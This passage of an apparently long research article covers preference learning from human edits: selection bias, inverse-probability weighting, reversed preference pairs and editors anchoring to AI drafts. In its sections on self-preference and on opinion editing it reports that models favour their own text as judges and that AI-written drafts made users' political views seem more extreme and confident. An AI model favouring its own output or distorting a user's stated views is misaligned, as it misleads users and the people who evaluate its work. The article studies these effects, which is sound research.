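Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state that every combination of features the model will have to judge needs a non-zero probability of appearing in the data. Statisticians call this general condition positivity. In the example, a comparison between a good list and prose, on a prompt that suits a list, has zero probability of appearing.

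They trained reward models without this overlap, using data from two kinds of judge. Judges who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, and judges who cared about harmlessness saw only prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The models then predicted each kind of judge's preferences on the other kind of prompt. Three designs all scored just below 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy rose as the researchers added such mismatched examples to the training data. The data were choice pairs with partly synthetic labels, so the result supports the statistical argument but doesn't measure the effect of selective editing.

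Even a small share of one-sided pairs can change how a reward model scores lists. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In 200 test pairs that differed only in whether the response had a list, the model scored the list version higher 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version was always marked as preferred. The figure rose to 71.5 per cent when these pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, and to 77.5 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent.

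These pairs favoured lists, whereas the edits in the example count against lists. The test also didn't separate prompts that suit a list from prompts that don't. The experiment began with no other evidence about lists, but in a large mixture of preference data, ordinary choice pairs might offset the edits.

### Why reweighting the edits isn't enough

The standard correction for selective data is inverse-probability weighting. If $e_i$ is the probability that someone edits draft $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on the resulting pair, the developer minimises

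$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{edited}} \frac{\ell_i}{e_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of all drafts. If people edit one in ten drafts of some kind, each of those edits counts ten times, so that it also represents the nine missing ones.

The 700 good lists have $e_i = 0$, so they contribute no terms to the sum for the weighting to enlarge. The other 300 have $e_i = 1$, and dividing by 1 leaves their terms unchanged, so the weighted loss is identical to the unweighted one.

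A very small probability is only a little better. If the developer has judges compare a random 1 per cent of the good lists with prose versions, this gives about seven pairs, each with a weight of 100. Their total weight is right on average, at 700, but would typically range from about 440 to 960 between samples. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes the same variance problem in recommender systems, where people choose which items to rate.

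In that example the developer sets the probability, but in a log of user feedback the developer has to estimate it, and it depends on response quality that nobody has observed. If 1,000 responses on one topic received 20 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, those counts would be equally consistent with three different shares of good responses: 25 per cent if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating, 50 per cent if dissatisfied users are three times as likely, and 75 per cent if they are nine times as likely.

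*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated user feedback on responses from UltraFeedback, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to leave feedback. A response counted as good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. By this standard, 62.5 per cent of the responses were good, but only 26.2 per cent of the feedback was positive. Inverse-probability weighting by topic raised the estimated share of good responses to only 37.9 per cent, because it corrected for some topics attracting more feedback but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to leave feedback within each topic.

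The study's best method estimated average quality at 54.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 37.6 to 72.0. It assumed in advance roughly how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. These assumptions suited the simulation unusually well, because the method took 7 per cent as the typical response rate of satisfied users, which was also the simulation's average. When the simulated users responded equally often whether satisfied or not, the method was off by 12.5 points and the raw feedback by only 2.5. The study didn't train a model on the feedback.

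In the study of copying, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets after hiding most of the labels, so that only some of the liked responses remained marked. On UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every unmarked response as disliked explained 15 per cent of the variation in the true labels. Inverse-probability weighting left this figure at 15 per cent, and on another dataset it reduced the figure from 12 to 6 per cent. Their method, ImplicitRM, separately estimates how likely a user is to like a response and how likely they are to act on it. It explained 52 per cent of the variation on UltraFeedback.

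They then trained Qwen2.5 7B to be safer with these reward models. Its score on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, was 83.8 with the naive reward model and 92.6 with ImplicitRM. So misinterpreting a lack of feedback can harm the final language model, at least in a simulation with likes instead of edits. It is less clear that ImplicitRM would work on a real log. The likelihood of the observed copies depends only on the product of the two probabilities, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes it has already separated those probabilities correctly.

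### How datasets treat the responses people like

Developers of edited datasets follow quite different rules about what to edit, and the rule determines what remains of a good response.

| What editors revise | Example | What remains of liked responses |
|---|---|---|
| The worse of two responses | Xu and colleagues | Nothing |
| The worse of two, with the better one in view | *TLCR* | Whatever the editor borrows from them |
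| The better of two responses | Llama 3 | A pair in which they beat the other response |
| Only answers that fail a check | Cheng and colleagues | Nothing |
| Any draft, keeping empty edits | Misra and colleagues | A target for SFT, but no signal for DPO |

Editing the worse of two responses still produces a pair for every prompt, even when both responses were good. If one response to a packing question is a list and the other is prose, the list is preferred, and an editor may well turn the prose into a list. The resulting pair compares prose with a list, which the earlier example lacked. Two lists would not produce this comparison, which is a reason to sample varied responses before editing. But Xu and colleagues trained only on the edited pairs, so the training data lost any strength of the preferred response that the editor didn't happen to add to the worse one.

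Llama 3's rule protects good responses better than editing only disliked outputs does, because a good list has already been preferred to another response, even if an edited version is later preferred to the list.

Keeping empty edits solves the problem for SFT. In the example, the targets would be 700 lists and 300 pieces of prose, each paired with the right kind of prompt. This may be another reason to combine SFT with DPO, as long as the SFT term includes the drafts that nobody changed.

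Asking people what they like doesn't necessarily balance the data. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both liked and disliked passages, but the annotators averaged only 0.5 likes per response, compared with 4.7 dislikes (145 and 1,303 in total). For Wikipedia articles, they marked about 14 dislikes for every like. Because the model rewrote only the disliked passages, a liked passage left unchanged appears in both responses of a pair and gets no direct reward. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators might skip the likes to save time, which would remove the little positive evidence there is.

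### Adding pairs in which the draft wins

The most direct remedy is to make worse versions of good drafts and use the originals as the chosen responses. For example, a developer could rewrite the 700 good lists as prose. If the small reward model ignores the prompt, the best value of $b$ is then 0.85 again. A model that uses the prompt can do much better, because it now has 700 pairs in which a list is appropriate and 300 in which it isn't. The developer could also spoil each of the 145 liked passages, leaving the rest of the response unchanged.

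Damaging unedited drafts to make pairs works only if those drafts were good. Suppose the editors had fixed only 150 of the 300 unsuitable lists. Damaging every unedited draft would then create 150 pairs in which the preferred response is one of the remaining unsuitable lists. For prompts that don't suit a list, these pairs would exactly cancel the 150 correct edits. It is safer to damage a smaller number of drafts that someone has read and approved.

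Another remedy changes the prompt and keeps both responses. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents over 20,000 paired examples in which the preference between the same two responses reverses when the context changes. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a model's own failures. If an editor has turned a list of consoling thoughts into a letter, the list would still be a good answer to "What could I mention in a letter of condolence?", so with that prompt the list becomes the chosen response and the letter the rejected one.

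The experiment started with 2,000 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Qwen3 4B answered each one three times, and only answers that met some but not all of the requirements were kept. Qwen then corrected its own answers using hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 1,443 ordinary edited pairs. Gemini then wrote new prompts for failed answers that were otherwise sound, and 282 of these passed validation. Answers with factual errors didn't qualify. The iron sentence in the crust example, for instance, is false whatever the prompt.

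The researchers trained one model with DPO on the ordinary pairs alone and another on both kinds, then compared log-ratios per token on 146 held-out examples. With the new prompt, the failed answer should have a higher log-ratio than its correction. After training on ordinary pairs alone, it did in only 6.8 per cent of cases. The average gap in favour of the correction was 0.54 with the original prompt and 0.35 with the new one, so about two thirds of the preference for the correction remained with a prompt where that preference was wrong.

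Adding the 282 reversed pairs raised the figure from 6.8 to 62.3 per cent, and the model still ranked the correction higher every time it was given the original prompt. Repeating 282 ordinary pairs instead left the figure at 6.8 per cent. Reversing the failed requirements mechanically, without describing what the answer had achieved, raised it to 32.9 per cent. When a different model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the test prompts, the figure rose from 9.3 to 61.6 per cent. Human annotators agreed with the reversed preference in 99 per cent of 200 cases.

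The average gap with the new prompts was close to zero after this training, so the reversed pairs mostly cancelled the unwanted rejection and taught only a weak preference for the failed answer. The test also measures ranking, so it doesn't show which answer the model would write.

On the third turn of Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over a conversation in several languages, the score fell from 69.5 to 66.1 after training on ordinary pairs but rose to 70.5 with the reversed pairs. When the researchers shuffled the new prompts among the pairs so that they no longer matched, the score was 68.3, so about half of the gain over ordinary pairs didn't depend on giving each answer a suitable prompt. Using more reversed pairs didn't always help. Raising their number from about 20 to 30 per cent of the ordinary pairs lowered the average score on IFBench from 35.5 to 32.8.

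This is close to a direct measurement of the bias in language model training, since every ordinary pair came from a failed answer and successful answers produced none. However, the failures mostly concerned format and wording, and a model made the corrections. When people edit only the drafts they dislike, the bias is still an inference from statistics. None of these studies compared a language model trained on a log of such edits with one trained on an unselected log, so the size of the loss is unknown.

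## How the draft holds the editor back

An edited draft may still differ from the answer the editor would have written from scratch. Without a draft, an editor might say that oxygen and silicon make up about three quarters of the Earth's crust and that aluminium comes third. Given the draft that ends in "iron", the same person changes one word and keeps the bare list.

This pull is called anchoring. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people's numerical estimates drift towards a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one. In editing, anchoring makes the probability of a revision, $q(y' \mid x, y)$, depend on the draft $y$. An editor free of anchoring would produce the same range of answers to a prompt whatever the draft.

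Some of this dependence is harmless, because an editor who finds two wordings equally good will keep whichever one is in the draft. The dependence does harm when the editor would have preferred something else, so a good test has to vary the draft and also judge the results.

### Correcting a parser

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had the same sentences analysed both from scratch and by correcting a draft. Five trained students worked on the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, marking each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. One student analysed each sentence from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different automatic parser, Turbo or RBG, without knowing where it came from.

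The table shows how well the parsers' original output matched each finished version, as the percentage of words with the same dependency and relation.

| Finished version | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected from RBG | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score equally well against the independent version. Each scores about 6 or 7 points higher against a version that students made by correcting its own output, so the finished analysis depends on which draft the student saw. Each also scores 2 or 3 points higher against corrections of the other parser's output, because the two parsers make some of the same choices.

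The fifth student then compared the versions wherever they differed, again without knowing their sources, and preferred the one written from scratch 57 to 64 per cent of the time. Anchoring therefore made the analyses somewhat worse as well as different. But two people had worked on each version written from scratch and only one on each corrected version, which may explain part of the preference. By contrast, Marcus and colleagues (1993) found that when labelling parts of speech, correcting a program's output was faster than starting from scratch and gave better, more consistent results, although no second person reviewed the versions made from scratch in that study.

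### Editing an opinion

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied a case in which, unlike in grammar correction, only the editor knows the right answer. They asked 1,501 people in the UK to respond to three political propositions each by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

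People edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were minor. The median similarity between the original and edited versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical. The researchers had planned to analyse how much people changed, but edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that they instead analysed whether people changed anything. Even when the model was given only the rating, not the writer's reasons for it, people edited fewer than 30 per cent of paragraphs.

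Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

A follow-up with 769 new writers shows directly that the draft matters. For some of them, the system generated several paragraphs and showed the one that two trained models predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. Both groups could edit freely, so writers given ordinary drafts approved more extreme statements than they needed to.

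Editors don't always stay this close to the draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 100 hospital clinicians, participants started 529 of 919 replies from the AI draft, but in 57 per cent of those they used no more than a tenth of the suggested text. In one example, the draft told a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician sympathised, advised four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Clinicians have information about their patients that the model lacks, and they are responsible for the advice. They also chose when to use a draft, so the study can't show how much the drafts influenced them.

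### Why editors stay close

There are at least four reasons why an editor might leave a draft mostly as it is, and each predicts something different.

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | People correct more when correcting becomes easier |
| Instructions to change little | Revisions move further from the draft without the instruction |
| Persuasion by the draft | People prefer the draft to an answer they have already written |
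| Overlooked errors | People make the correction once someone points to the passage |

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied how much work it took to correct an error. They had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (68 per cent against 66). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

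Saving effort doesn't fully explain why people stick to a draft. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), five annotators labelled each excerpt from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Without suggestions, the majority's labels included 40 per cent of those GPT-4 would have chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81 to 87 per cent, yet they took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54. An extra question about the suggestions may account for the added time, but people clearly weren't agreeing with GPT-4 to finish sooner, though they may still have saved themselves some thinking.

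The political writers offer the best evidence of persuasion, because they had already written their own paragraph and could have chosen it with no extra work. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. These writers may really have preferred the AI paragraph, even though they would not have written it themselves.

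Röttger and colleagues also tested whether writers accepted the distortions because they didn't know about them. In a separate experiment, some writers had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI version and chose it about as often as writers who saw no warning. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably isn't the reason and that writers may accept the distortion in return for clearer prose. But a general warning doesn't show which sentence goes too far, so some writers may have believed it and still found nothing to change.

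Highlighting possible errors is a better test of whether editors overlook them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations, in machine translations that 24 professional translators then corrected. Translators who saw possible errors highlighted fixed 16 to 20 per cent more of the planted ones than those who saw plain text. Those who saw plain text presumably overlooked the errors they left, since no professional would knowingly leave a reversed number in a medical abstract. Each condition had only three translators per language, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

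People notice some kinds of error more easily than others. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures and 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Omissions may be even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, points out that an editor has to notice that something is missing, with nothing on the page to correct.

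None of these experiments varied how much the editors were told to change. These instructions matter most for model editors, whose prompts often ask for minimal edits.

### Do models defend their own drafts?

A model revising its own draft might also resist correction because it wrote the draft. Models often favour their own text when they judge quality, as ten of the eleven models in the conversation study described earlier did. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether this preference also makes models less willing to accept corrections.

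One experiment used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. When a model's draft broke an instruction, a small edit was generated, and the program confirmed that it fixed the error. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, where the prompt described the text only as "a draft response".

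In a phase with 27 drafts, authors and fresh models both accepted 84.0 per cent of the good edits. In a second phase, with 85 drafts and four model families, authors rejected 15.3 per cent and fresh models 20.4 per cent. The difference of −5.1 points (95 per cent interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that authors defended their drafts, although a small effect is possible. Authors gave a specific objection for 38 of their 39 rejections, for instance that adding a name had spoilt a limerick's rhyme scheme.

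The fresh models differed a lot in strictness, rejecting between 9 and 44 per cent of the edits depending on whose drafts they saw. This makes the comparison within each family unreliable. Guey and Bougault also used older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, because stronger ones made too few mistakes. Judging whether a text contains a required word involves little taste, so self-preference could be stronger when a model revises style or argument.

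Accepting a correction is also easier than finding the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error either at the end of a model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own answer has a "blind spot" of $1 - 28/80 = 65$ per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it.

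Most of these errors were planted, and Tsui attributes the effect to where the text appears in the conversation rather than who wrote it. A developer can therefore reduce the effect by presenting the draft as text from the user. But when Tsui did this with errors the models had made and missed, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. For most of a model's real errors, a different editor or an outside check will probably help more than a new conversation.

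A model may stay close to a draft even when it does not defend it. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly improve 50 conference abstracts while preserving their claims, methods and numbers. With random sampling switched off, the first revision changed about 6 per cent of the text, and after an average of 2.6 rounds the model reached a version it left unchanged.

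Wu and colleagues interpret this as movement towards a form the model prefers. In a sample of ten, a Gemini judge chose the final version every time. But published abstracts need little correction, and the instruction to preserve the content limits how far a revision can go. Starting from several different abstracts of the same paper would show whether the model has one preferred version or stops near where it began.

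### What anchoring does to the training data

A simple model shows why anchoring matters more for imitation than for preference learning. Take some measurable feature of a response, such as its length. Let $d$ be its value in the draft, $o$ its value in the answer the editor would have written independently, and $r$ its value in the revision. Suppose the editor closes a share $\lambda$ of the gap:

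$$r = d + \lambda\,(o - d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ there is no anchoring, and with $\lambda = 0$ the editor does not change the feature. If the draft has 300 words and the editor's own answer would have 100, then $\lambda = 0.3$ gives a revision of 240 words.

A model that imitates this revision learns to write 240 words, more than twice as many as the editor would have written. Further rounds of editing could close more of the gap, as in Misra and colleagues' theory, but a single log can't. A preference pair ranks the 240-word version above the 300-word one, which is the right direction for any $\lambda$ above zero, but it doesn't indicate that the model should stop at 100 words.

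The same happens with errors that nobody notices. In the longer crust example, the editor corrects the claim about iron but keeps the clause that calls silicon a mineral group. SFT on the revision makes this false clause more probable. In DPO, both responses contain the clause, so its effect largely cancels and the model learns little about silicon from the pair.

An edit can improve a draft and still leave it with the wrong overall approach. If the draft offers condolences as a bullet list and the editor only tidies the list, the preference pair trains the model to write tidier lists when a letter would have been better.

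Anchoring also inflates the model's test scores. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels, against two sets of human labels. The score was 0.47 against labels people had chosen independently and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Similarly, a developer who uses corrected drafts as reference answers will overestimate the model that wrote the drafts.

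### The case for staying close

Anchoring has an advantage, because a revision close to the draft is more likely to be something the model can learn to write. An expert's independent answer may rely on facts the model doesn't know or a style far from its own, and it differs from the draft in many ways unrelated to quality.

In the CLAIR experiments, GPT-4-turbo's revisions worked better than its fresh answers in preference pairs, but worse as imitation targets. This fits the model above, in which anchoring to the draft harms an imitation target more than a preference pair. A developer could therefore use fresh answers for supervised fine-tuning and revisions for preference pairs.

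### Reducing the pull

The most direct remedy is to have people write their own answers before they see a draft. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for classifying speakers, made their own judgments before the researchers showed them the model's. They could still benefit from the model's output, which helped to find cases they had missed. In routine work, they had often missed about half of the cases to which a label applied. Writing first doesn't make later editing independent, though. Röttger and colleagues' writers had written first and still left most AI paragraphs unedited, so the first answer has to be kept as separate data.

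Writing every answer from scratch is expensive, and giving different editors different drafts of the same answer is a cheaper way to measure the pull. In the simple model, two drafts with values $d_1$ and $d_2$ lead to revisions that differ by

$$r_1 - r_2 = (1 - \lambda)(d_1 - d_2)$$

Suppose a second draft has 200 words and its revision 170. The drafts differ by 100 words and the revisions by 70, so $\lambda$ is 0.3. The first editor removed 60 words, so the independent answer would be $60/0.3 = 200$ words shorter than the first draft, or 100 words long. A real estimate would need averages over many prompts and editors, and it becomes unreliable when $\lambda$ is close to zero. It also assumes that $\lambda$ is the same for both drafts, which a small sample of independent answers would test.

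Comparing several drafts can also show where independent work is most worthwhile. Berzak and colleagues looked at cases in which a reviewer had approved a parser's choice that differed from the independent version. Judges preferred the independent version 74 to 85 per cent of the time when a second parser had disagreed with the first, but only 52 to 58 per cent of the time when the two had agreed. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the parts on which parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. For written answers, an editor could check the facts that several drafts share and research those on which they differ. Drafts from closely related models would be less useful, because they may make the same mistakes.

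Making people think before they accept a suggestion can also help. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), 129 students received suggestions for improving a research proposal. Half the suggestions were deliberately flawed; one cited an invented theory, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to choose whether to accept each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones, while those who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41 per cent. Acceptance of the sound suggestions didn't fall; it was 81 per cent in the first group and 86 per cent in the second.

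Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections when only rejecting a figure required extra work. Tao and colleagues had students write a justification whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting was no longer the easier choice. An editing tool could likewise ask for a short reason when someone leaves a passage unchanged. However, the students' reasons were often superficial, and they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.
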